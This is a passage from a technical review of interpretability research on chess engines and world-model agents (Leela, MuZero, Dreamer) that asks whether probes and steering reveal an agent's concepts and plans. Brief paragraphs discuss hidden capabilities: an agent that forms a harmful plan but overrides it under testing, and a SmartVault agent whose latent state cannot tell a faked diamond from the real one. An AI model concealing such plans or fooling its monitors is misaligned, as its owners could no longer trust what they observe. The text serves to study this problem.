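To check that this wasn't the result of trying many settings, the researchers chose the concept, layer and strength on one half of the general puzzles and measured the effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The chosen concept was always related to safety, and in 180 splits it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. They also tried 50 random directions, which helped much less on average.

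### Did the safety concepts cause the mistakes?

The controls make it unlikely that any large disturbance would have had the same effect. But the steering direction could simply represent a preference for captures. Any direction that makes Leela choose forcing moves will help with forgotten puzzles, because in 98.3% of them the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces that move with a quiet one.

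Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes such types of move. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. All four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicts, with the opponent's threats standing out most and Leela's own king safety only slightly above the prediction. So the type of move seems to explain only part of the effect.

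The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the correct move had not ranked first at any layer. This fits the causal explanation less well, because the lens had found no earlier solution in those puzzles for caution to override. The lens may have missed some solutions, but steering may also make Leela more aggressive in general, which would help because puzzle solutions are usually aggressive.

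Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence. Pushing Leela towards exposing the enemy king there worked almost as well, though Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved, instead of 129. The push recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and in these the researchers tracked the correct move's probability through the network. It stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early push therefore seems to weaken the override rather than help Leela find the solution sooner.

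The researchers built the steering direction from its effect on the final move probabilities. The steering result therefore shows that a push against caution is enough to restore many solutions, but not that activity along that direction removed them. A more direct test would take the unsteered network, remove only its activity along that direction, and check whether the correct move returns. The researchers call the steering a proof of concept and acknowledge that they don't know precisely how the network implements its caution. I expect steering to do more harm in ordinary games than the 129 lost puzzles suggest, because the quiet move is often right in those games.

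### What training asked for

Leela may fail these puzzles because its training rewarded the wrong answer. The policy head learns to match how often a tree search visits each move, so if the search visited the quiet move most, the network would have learned to give that move the highest probability. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings.

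The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and visited it most often in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would almost always have favoured the solution. By the error measure used in training, layer 13 was closer to the target than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 7.3% of solved ones. The researchers conclude that the training objective didn't cause the errors. In their view, Leela learned to be cautious in ways that suit the positions it trained on, then applied that caution to unfamiliar positions where it was wrong.

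If Leela used layer 13's top move instead of the last layer's, it would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that it now solves. In normal play, tree search corrects most of the mistakes. With a budget of 800 positions, the complete engine finds the correct move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles.

### A plan that does not decide the move

For ontology identification, correctly locating a concept or plan therefore doesn't establish that it determines what the agent does. In many forgotten puzzles, a probe can read the third move, and intervening on that move's square changes the probability of the correct first move. By the usual standard, Leela causally uses that representation, but it affects only the probability of a move that Leela doesn't play.

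Suppose the SmartVault's owners found where its controller represents a plan to lock the doors when a thief enters. A reporter that read this plan perfectly would still mislead them if later layers usually overrode it and left the doors open. The owners would also have to check how often the plan they read matches what the vault does, especially in unfamiliar situations.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent has no plan because it never acts on one. Sandmann and colleagues connect their results to concerns about hidden capabilities, which exist in a model's internal computations but don't appear in its behaviour, and which may surface when its inputs change. If an agent computed a harmful plan and overrode it in every test, the test results would show no harm, but its owners would be relying on the override continuing to work.

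## MuZero's latent states, trained only on reward, value and policy

The studies of AlphaZero and Leela all probed networks that take real positions as input, so researchers could label each one. MuZero instead searches through latent states. DeepMind trained these states only to predict reward, value and policy, so a state may not encode the whole board, and a given human concept may not be recoverable from it.

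### Three functions and one loss

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built MuZero from three functions trained together.

| Function | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) | A latent state for the current situation |
| Dynamics | rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) | The reward for an action and the next latent state |
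| Prediction | pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) | Move probabilities and the expected result |

The superscript is the number of imagined actions, so s³ is the latent state after three of them. In chess, the observations o are the last 100 board positions. In Atari games, they are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.

Training uses stretches of recorded games. The network encodes the situation at time t, applies g five times with the actions that the agent really took, and makes its predictions at every step. The loss compares them with what happened:

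Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the observed reward and π is the share of visits that the tree search gave each move. The value target z is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward collected over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of later reward. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The latent state appears in none of these terms. MuZero's loss has no term such as ‖d(sᵏ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖², where d is a decoder that tries to redraw the board or screen from the latent state. Dreamer's training has a term of this kind, which requires the latent state to contain enough information for the drawing. MuZero's loss also has no term such as ‖sᵏ − h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ)‖², which would make the imagined latent state match the encoding of what the agent then observed. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues,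 2021) notes that the imagined and encoded states need not match.

Schrittwieser and colleagues left these terms out so that the network would not spend capacity on irrelevant detail. In their words, the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Without them, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record at the time across 57 Atari games. In Go, its search performed about as well as one that used the true rules, even when both ran for about 100 times longer than in training.

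AlphaZero also uses the rules to exclude illegal moves and to stop the search when a game ends. MuZero excludes illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, its search can include illegal moves and continue past checkmate. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the value should stay the same however far the search continues. All positions in which White has given checkmate could therefore share a single latent state.

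### Value equivalence

*Value equivalence* is the formal name for getting the values right, whatever else a model gets wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define it with the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of value by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

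where A is the action that π selects in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and therefore its own operator T̃_π. It is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

This is a strict condition when V is large. If V contains every possible function, no model except the true environment can meet it. Proper value equivalence requires only that

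ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where v_π(s) is the total discounted reward that π can expect from s in the real environment, and ṽ_π(s) is the same quantity in the model.

Many inaccurate models satisfy this second condition. Grimm and colleagues trained one on a grid of four connected rooms, where the agent can't move diagonally. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, but the errors balanced out and every policy had the correct value. Grimm and colleagues also proved that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment, even if the model is wrong about how things move.

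### A lamp that affects no reward

Suppose a robot is two steps from its charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A lamp in the room is red or blue, but its colour doesn't affect the robot's movements or reward. If the robot walks straight to the charger, the value is 0.9 from two steps away and 1 from one step away, whatever the lamp's colour.

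If V contained every function, a model in which the red lamp turns blue at every step would fail the first condition. For example, V would include the function that is 1 when the lamp is red and 0 otherwise. If the lamp actually stays red, the one-step update for this function from two steps away is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the faulty model gives 0. This function isn't the value of walking to the charger, so the error doesn't violate proper value equivalence for that policy.

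The encoder can even drop the colour altogether. If h gives "two steps away, red" and "two steps away, blue" the same latent state, then f and g will make the same predictions for both, and those predictions can all be correct. No probe, whether linear or a large neural network, could then recover the colour, because its input would be the same in both situations. If the colours were equally common, no probe could be right more than half the time.

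However, the loss does not force the encoder to merge them. The encoder could keep one activation that is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the other functions could ignore it without making the predictions any worse. The penalty on large weights only slightly favours dropping the colour, and an encoder with random initial weights will probably pass some of it on. Two MuZero agents could therefore play identically while a probe for the lamp's colour succeeds on one and fails on the other.

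What the model must represent also depends on which policies it has to evaluate. Consider a policy that walks to the charger only when the lamp is red. From two steps away, its value is 0.9 under a red lamp and 0 under a blue one, so a model must represent the colour to evaluate this policy correctly. The theorem by Grimm and colleagues about irrelevant features therefore assumes that no policy in Π has values that depend on those features. Under some simplifying assumptions, they showed that MuZero's loss limits the value error for only the agent's current policy, and responding to the lamp would not increase that policy's reward. When they added a loss term for the agent's past policies, MuZero's median Atari score improved.

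Dead cells in Hex are a real counterpart to the lamp, since they never affect the result. Two boards that differ only in who owns a piece on a dead cell have the same value and winning moves, so MuZero could treat them as one board.

The SmartVault's predictor had to forecast the camera footage, so it had to represent a swapped diamond somewhere. Suppose the owners instead trained a MuZero-style agent with a reward for footage that looks good to people. Leaving the diamond in place and replacing it with a perfect fake would earn the same reward, so the agent could represent both outcomes with the same latent state. No reporter reading that state could then tell them apart, however well the owners trained it.

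### MountainCar in four numbers

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined what MuZero's latent states contain. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used MountainCar, a control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, completely describe the true state. The latent state in their main example had four numbers, which they projected onto three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

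At the start of training, the latent states for all situations lay in almost the same place. By the end, they formed a curved sheet on which the grid of positions and velocities was visible. The grid was stretched in some places and compressed in others, but MuZero had recovered most of the true state without being trained to.

Value determined much of the sheet's shape, with low-value states towards one side and high-value states towards the other. Some pairs of states have nearly the same position and velocity but very different values, because the car needs a long run-up to get from one to the other. The two states in each of these pairs were far apart in the latent space. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero groups states that are easy to reach from each other. They acknowledge that in MountainCar this is hard to distinguish from grouping by value, because there is only one starting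 region and one goal.

Two features of the setup make this recovery less surprising. First, position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so MuZero needs them to predict value, and MountainCar has nothing like the lamp. Second, MuZero rescales each latent state so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. This leaves only two of the four entries free to vary, the same number as in the true state. The researchers judged the match from pictures and did not train probes, so there is no accuracy score to compare with AlphaZero's.

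They then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding each real observation with h, and once by encoding only the first observation and applying g repeatedly with the same actions to produce an imagined path. The imagined path ran through a completely different region of the latent space from the encoded one, which the researchers also saw repeatedly in other experiments. The two paths would have coincided if imagined states meant the same as encoded ones.

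MuZero could still work if its encoder and dynamics function stored the same information in different places. Suppose the encoder writes the car's position in the first entry of the latent state and leaves the second at 0, while the dynamics function does the reverse. If f and g read the sum of the two entries, every prediction can be correct. But a sparse probe trained on encoded states would put all its weight on the first entry, so it would output a position of 0 for every imagined state. This is a serious problem for ontology identification, because a probe that works on the present situation may fail on the futures the agent is comparing, even though their latent states also contain the position.

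A test with "blindfolded" agents suggests that the imagined states remained useful. These agents saw the true state only at fixed intervals and relied on their own predictions in between. All the versions still solved MountainCar when they saw the true state every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. The researchers ran this test once per version.

De Vries and colleagues also tried adding each of the missing loss terms. Both terms brought the two paths closer together, especially the one that penalises the distance between imagined and encoded states. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With the distance term, one agent could go 200 steps without a new observation. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero that needs much less data, includes a consistency term with the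 same purpose.

### Plans the agent would not choose

Even if a probe could read imagined states perfectly, the future they represent might be wrong. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures this error by comparing the discounted rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the real environment gave. The experiments used 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

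For the policy the agent was following, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An agent whose model undervalues a good strategy will struggle to find it by searching in that model.

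To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with and without the policy prior, the move probabilities from f that normally guide the search.

| Environment | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but much worse than with the true model | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone |
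| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the action sequences that the search explored were smaller with the prior. The prior steers the search towards familiar actions, which the model predicts best. AlphaZero's prior mainly saves time, whereas MuZero's also keeps the search away from futures that its model predicts badly.

This was a harsh test of the model. The researchers replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. In Lunar Lander, this play ran for up to 128 steps, although training had used only ten. Planning with the value head clearly beat the policy alone in all three environments. MuZero's success with very long searches in Go also suggests that the weakness is much milder in some games.

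The SmartVault's owners most need accurate answers about strange plans, such as one that tampers with the camera. If the agent rarely tries anything similar, its model may predict the consequences badly, and a direct translator would faithfully report the wrong prediction.

### Decoded boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned imagined states into pictures. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, each time with a decoder that redraws the board or screen from the latent state. The training loss included the decoder's error and, for the Atari games, a consistency term. The latent states were therefore not trained on reward, value and policy alone, and the pictures show what they can hold when they are also trained for reconstruction.

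The decoder reconstructed current Go positions accurately and made some mistakes on the larger Gomoku board. In both games, imagined boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. Atari was harder, and the imagined screens followed the real ones over five steps, the length used in training, but not over much longer sequences.

In Breakout, the decoder often failed to draw the ball, even from the current screen. The latent state may well have included the ball anyway, since the agent averaged about 359 points, which would be very difficult without tracking it. The ball covers only a few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. A probe trained on the ball's coordinates would be a much better test of whether the latent state contained its position.

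Guei and colleagues also varied the weight of the decoder's error in the loss. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly incorrect at weights up to 15 and much better at weights of 25 or more, while the scores showed no clear trend. This would be expected if the agent can play equally well with or without most of the picture in its latent state. But a lower weight also trains the decoder less, which alone could explain the poor pictures. Training a decoder afterwards, on the frozen latent states of an ordinary MuZero agent, would distinguish these explanations.

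The researchers decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku and found positions that the rules do not allow. In some, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of a game, although the decoded boards became blurry. A probe for "White has five in a row" would have no correct label in these states, since the rules define no such position. Games are useful for ontology identification mainly because the true state is known, but this holds for only some of the states that MuZero's search visits.

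Planning can tolerate such errors because the search averages many value estimates. If a move's true value is 0.6 and three estimates are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, each estimate is wrong but they average to 0.6. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single estimates. This tolerance has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, but good play is still weak evidence that an agent has imagined the right board.

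### The missing concept probes

No one seems to have probed MuZero for human concepts the way McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero. None of the MuZero studies above trained a probe for a concept such as a threat or the bishop pair, and searches found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that did so with MuZero or EfficientZero.

Two recent papers come close to this question. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) mathematically analyzes MuZero's way of learning latent states in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes IRIS and DIAMOND, world models that learn to simulate the game itself, on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the score and the positions of objects, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. MuZero might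 not give the same result, because it isn't trained to predict the next frame.

A researcher could test this by training MuZero on Hex without a decoder, freezing it, and probing for two concepts: bridges, which help to decide who wins, and the owner of pieces on dead cells, which has no effect on the result. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of each concept can be recovered without training. The researcher would then repeat the test on states imagined one to five legal moves ahead, taking the labels from a real board after the same moves. If a probe for bridges worked on encoded states but failed on imagined ones, a second probe trained on the imagined states would show whether MuZero had lost the information or only stored it differently.

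## Dreamer's latent states and the physics of simple simulators

Unlike MuZero's loss, Dreamer's compares imagined states with what the agent later observes. It also trains the latent state to reproduce the observations. Both should make Dreamer's latents easier to match with human concepts. Tests on simple simulators partly support this. Probes usually find the positions of objects in latents like Dreamer's, but the model may predict changes in those positions badly, even when the agent earns a high reward.

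### A latent state in two parts

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of the agent and the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a training curriculum. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which splits the latent state into a deterministic part h and a stochastic part z. At each step, the model computes

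hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)
zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

where a is the action, x is the observation and ~ means "sampled from". The first line updates the model's memory. The second predicts the new z before the observation arrives, and the third infers z once it has arrived. Other parts of the network use h and z together to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues and reconstruct the observation.

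Suppose a robot turns away from its charger and opens a door to a room with a red or a blue lamp. The new image doesn't show the charger, but h can still record where it is. Before the door opens, p can give each colour a probability of 50%. Once the image shows the lamp, q can give the correct colour a probability close to 100%.

### What the losses require

DreamerV3 trains the world model on the sum of three losses:

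L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred is the loss for predicting the observation x, the reward r and the continuation signal c, which is 0 when the episode ends and 1 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution p is from the inferred distribution q. The operator sg treats its argument as a constant when gradients are computed. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the inference, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to infer states that are easier to predict.

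A model could make its latents easy to predict by leaving most of the information out of them. To discourage this, Hafner and colleagues switch off both KL losses whenever the divergence is below 1. If the encoder were certain of the latent state, the losses would switch off once the model predicted that state with a probability of about 37%, since −ln 0.37 is roughly 1.

Dreamer must encode the colour of a lamp to reconstruct an image of the room, even if the lamp affects no reward and MuZero could ignore it. Reconstruction is a weaker safeguard for small objects, such as the Breakout ball that MuZero's added decoder often failed to draw. Dreamer's KL losses also compare predicted latents with inferred ones only one step ahead, starting from a memory that already includes every earlier observation, so no loss term checks a latent predicted ten steps ahead.

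*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that drop the reconstruction. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's summary of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer aligns the latent state with the summary of the current one. Their latents need to contain only what the encoder keeps, so the lamp's colour could disappear again.

### Learning from imagined rollouts

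Dreamer trains its policy inside the world model. It starts from the latent state of a recorded moment. An actor network chooses an action, f updates the memory, p samples the next z, and the cycle repeats up to a prediction horizon of 16 steps. A critic network estimates the value v of each imagined state, which accounts for rewards beyond the horizon. The return at each step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

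with γ = 0.997. The constant λ sets how much the return relies on the critic's estimate and how much on the imagined rewards that follow. Training then makes actions more likely if their returns exceed the critic's estimate.

When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it infers the current latent state and samples an action from the actor, without imagining future trajectories. This leaves researchers no search tree to examine for a plan. Each new observation can also correct the latent state before an error grows. Poor long-range predictions can therefore harm the policy during training, but they don't directly affect the actions it selects afterwards.

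### When a latent model is faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether successful agents have accurate models of their environments. Let e(s) be the latent that a model infers when the true state is s, let f(s, a) be the true next state after action a, and let f̂ be the model's own dynamics. They call the model faithful if it meets two conditions:

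1. f̂(e(s), a) = e(f(s, a)) for every state and action.
2. Different states always have different latents.

The first condition requires that taking a real step and then encoding the result gives the same latent as encoding first and then predicting. The second requires that the encoding loses no information about the state. If a lamp's colour never changes or affects anything else, a model that leaves the colour out can meet the first condition but not the second. A model that stores everything but always predicts that nothing will move meets the second condition but not the first.

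To measure violations of the first condition, the researchers introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model infers a latent at the start of each test episode, then predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions and no further observations. LRC compares the predicted latent ẑ with the latent z that the model infers from what really happened. The researchers compute an r² for each coordinate and weight it by that coordinate's variance, which is equivalent to

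LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where the sums run over episodes and z̄ is the average inferred latent. As with a probe's r², a perfect score is 100% and always predicting the average gives 0%. Worse predictions make the score negative. For example, if the latent is a single number whose inferred values in three episodes are 1, 3 and 5, predictions of 5, 3 and 1 give an LRC of 1 − 32/8, or −300%. Because DreamerV3's predictions are random, the researchers averaged 500 rollouts for each episode.

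A model that gave every situation nearly the same latent could also predict its latents well, so a high LRC does not show that the latents contain the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained probes to check whether they do.

### Perfect probes with faulty dynamics

Probes have the opposite weakness. Suppose a cart is at position 0 and moves one metre per step. A model stores both numbers exactly but wrongly halves the velocity after every step. It predicts that the cart will be at 1.75 metres after three steps, but the cart will actually be at 3 metres. A probe on the current latent still recovers the correct position and velocity, because it never uses the model's rule for the next step.

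Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this on CartPole, where a controller has to swing a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Their planner used the true simulator instead of a learned world model. At each decision, it tried 50 random action sequences and carried out the first action of the best one. They then corrupted one part at a time with 15 levels of noise.

| What the planner works with | Where the noise goes | Probe accuracy | Effect on the planner |
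|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | Dynamics | Perfect for linear and nonlinear probes | Reward falls along with LRC |
| The state after a reversible nonlinear transformation | Dynamics | Poor for linear probes even without noise, perfect for nonlinear ones | Reward falls along with LRC |
| An imperfect reversal of that transformation | Encoder | Remains high | LRC collapses, but reward can stay high |

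The perfect scores follow from how the researchers built the test, so they show what probes can miss but not how often trained models have this fault. The last row shows that LRC can mislead too, because a small error in the starting state can grow over a long rollout and ruin the LRC while a planner that starts afresh at every decision still performs well.

### Three world models and three simple tasks

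The main experiments used three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns from reconstruction and reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own future latents. It has no policy, so the researchers gave it a planner that uses the trained model to search for good actions.

The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright with a motor) and Reacher (touching a target with a two-jointed arm). Three to six numbers fully describe the state in each. The researchers trained every model on the true state and, separately, on images, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each task, using random actions chosen to cover a wide range of states.

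DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards while predicting their own latents badly, even a few steps ahead. Models trained on images were much worse at prediction than those trained on the true state. For CartPole, the LRC after ten steps was:

| Model | Trained on the true state | Trained on images | Trained on images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
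| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The probes were small neural networks. The researchers expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, which can learn little more than a typical value. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7% for positions and angles. For velocities, they were between 3 and 22%, and models trained on the true state did much better than those trained on images. The image-trained models therefore represented positions fairly well but velocities less accurately.

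High LRC did not guarantee a high reward either. On CartPole, LeWM earned 757 points when trained on the true state but only 151 when trained on images, even though its LRC after ten steps was still 96.7%. The researchers point out that swinging the pole up requires coordination over more than 30 steps.

The LRC gaps between model families are hard to interpret. Each model is scored in its own latent space, and DreamerV3's 1,536 numbers have to support reconstruction, while LeWM's 192 are trained to be predictable. LeWM also had an advantage because half of its training data came from the same random process as the test episodes. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own experience, which increasingly consists of competent play. MuZero's model was less accurate for actions the agent was unlikely to choose, and the same may be true of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Measuring LRC on episodes in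 which each agent follows its own policy would show how much of the error comes from unfamiliar actions.

A low LRC also doesn't prove that the predicted latent contains the wrong physics. Like the imagined states in MuZero, it may hold the right information in a different place. The researchers decoded the predicted CartPole latents into physical states, and the decoded states also departed from the true path within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. But they had trained the probes on inferred latents, so this doesn't settle whether the information was missing.

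### Supplying the missing velocities

A single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is swinging, so a model has to work out velocity from several images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether having to infer velocity explains the poor predictions. They trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities along with the images. During the test rollouts, these models received velocities only at the start and had to predict them after that.

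The normalised velocity error fell from about 10 or 11% to under 2% for TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Both also predicted their latents better, TD-MPC2 much better. When the researchers gave these two models only one image at a time and no velocities, the error rose to about 130%, worse than the shuffled control.

The velocities did not help DreamerV3. The researchers say they had no effect on its predictions, but its LRC after ten steps was lower with them than without. They suggest the velocities may not have helped because, in DreamerV3's architecture, the inferred distribution q has access to them through the encoder but the predicted distribution p does not, so the two may no longer match.

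Although predictions improved, TD-MPC2's reward hardly changed, DreamerV3's fell, and LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178. Velocity therefore explains part of the difference in LRC between images and true states, but supplying it did not make LeWM a good controller.

### The same state in harder coordinates

Images also present the state in an inconvenient form. To study this separately, the researchers passed CartPole's five state variables through a fixed transformation with up to three layers before giving them to the model. Each layer mixes the five numbers with a linear map. Between layers, any negative number is multiplied by 0.2, so −3 becomes −0.6. Every step can be reversed, so the model still receives all the information in the original state.

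LeWM's reward and LRC both fell as the number of layers increased. It solved the task with no layers or one, but failed with two or three. The nonlinear step comes only between layers, so a single layer is purely linear, and LeWM failed as soon as the mixture became nonlinear. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two.

As with the Game of Fifteen, the form of the information matters as well as its content. Even when a system's input contains a concept, researchers can't assume that the system will learn to represent it in a usable form.

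### A goal stated through a probe

LeWM's planner is a small working example of what ontology identification is for. The original version scores a sequence of actions by how close the final predicted latent is to the latent of a goal. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead used a decoder, trained on labelled states, to translate every predicted latent into physical variables. They then stated the goal in those terms. For CartPole, the planner minimises

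Σ [x̂² + (cos θ̂ − 1)² + (sin θ̂)²]

where x̂ is the decoded distance of the cart from the centre, θ̂ is the decoded angle of the pole from upright, and the sum runs over the predicted steps. This earned a higher reward than using the goal's latent.

The approach solved CartPole when given the true state but failed when given images, even though the normalised error in decoding positions was only slightly above 1%. Evidently, finding the pole's angle accurately in the current latent was not enough for the planner to reach a goal defined by that angle. Keon Woo Kim (2026) argues more generally, in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, that researchers should not treat good probe results or video predictions as evidence that a model can plan. A latent can support accurate predictions without distinguishing the states that matter for choosing an action.

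### How agents succeed with weak models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested, for why DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 do well despite poor latent prediction. Their training may allow shortcuts that work only for the task, or the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the weak dynamics model. In the second case, a researcher who probed only the world model would miss some of the agent's information about its environment.

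In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents, including DreamerV3, and froze their trained world models. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each model and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. DreamerV3's original policy scored −5.5, while the new one scored −20.9, almost the minimum. New policies trained inside DreamerV3's frozen models also did worse in 23 of 26 Atari games.

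Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model needs to be accurate only for behavior close to the current policy's, because the agent keeps collecting real experience and using it to correct the model. When they froze the models earlier and let the original policies continue learning, DreamerV3 got worse, as this explanation predicts, but one of the other agents did not. They used one training seed for each reproduced agent, so the exact scores are uncertain, although the drop was large in four of the five.

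They also watched the frozen models generate games under an independent policy. In one of DreamerV3's, the ball disappeared. To prevent this, they added a loss for errors in the part of the image that contains the ball:

L_ball = Σ m(x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

Here x is the true image, x̂ is the reconstruction, and m is 1 for pixels in the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the size of the ball keeps errors in the ball from counting for little just because it is small. In a separate comparison with three seeds, policies that learned from images generated by DreamerV3's model scored −13.4 on average with this loss and −19.2 without it.

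This is a different approach to ontology identification, since it trains the model to represent a concept people have already chosen. It works best for things people can outline in a picture. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't naturally extend to rules or physical mechanisms.

### Decoding the ball in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang's study of Breakout and Pong covers the world models IRIS and DIAMOND, neither of which is a version of Dreamer. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from an image. Both are larger visual models than a five-number simulator requires. However, the study is small, with a single author, two games and 10,000 frames per game, and it reports interventions only for IRIS on Breakout.

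In Breakout, a linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an r² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. It predicted the vertical position less accurately, with an r² of 0.58 and 0.57. The paddle's position and the score could be decoded almost perfectly, but the same was true from the raw pixels, so these results are weak evidence about what the networks learned. The ball's position is better evidence because the probe on raw pixels failed to recover it.

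Most of the information about the ball in IRIS came from the part that encodes single frames. A probe on that part reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which predicts change, added only 0.02. The probes used one frame at a time and did not test for velocity, so they measured how well the models represent the current state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's models were also strongest at representing the current state.

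Zhang intervened on IRIS by adding increasing multiples of a probe's direction to its activations. Larger multiples changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. But almost any direction could produce this pattern, and Zhang describes no comparison with random ones. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed. To show that IRIS causally uses the ball's position, a researcher would have to check that shifting the activations "left" makes the model predict a ball further to the left.

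Results on Pong suggest that a world model can encode the ball's position accurately and still simulate the game poorly. Zhang's linear probe recovered the ball's position from DIAMOND with an r² of 0.98. Lu and colleagues trained a different copy of DIAMOND on the same game, and a new policy trained inside the frozen model scored −9.6, compared with 19.7 for the original policy. Nobody has reported both measurements on the same copy, though doing so would be an easy way to test whether a trained model can combine excellent probe scores with poor dynamics.

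### Probing and editing DreamerV3 directly

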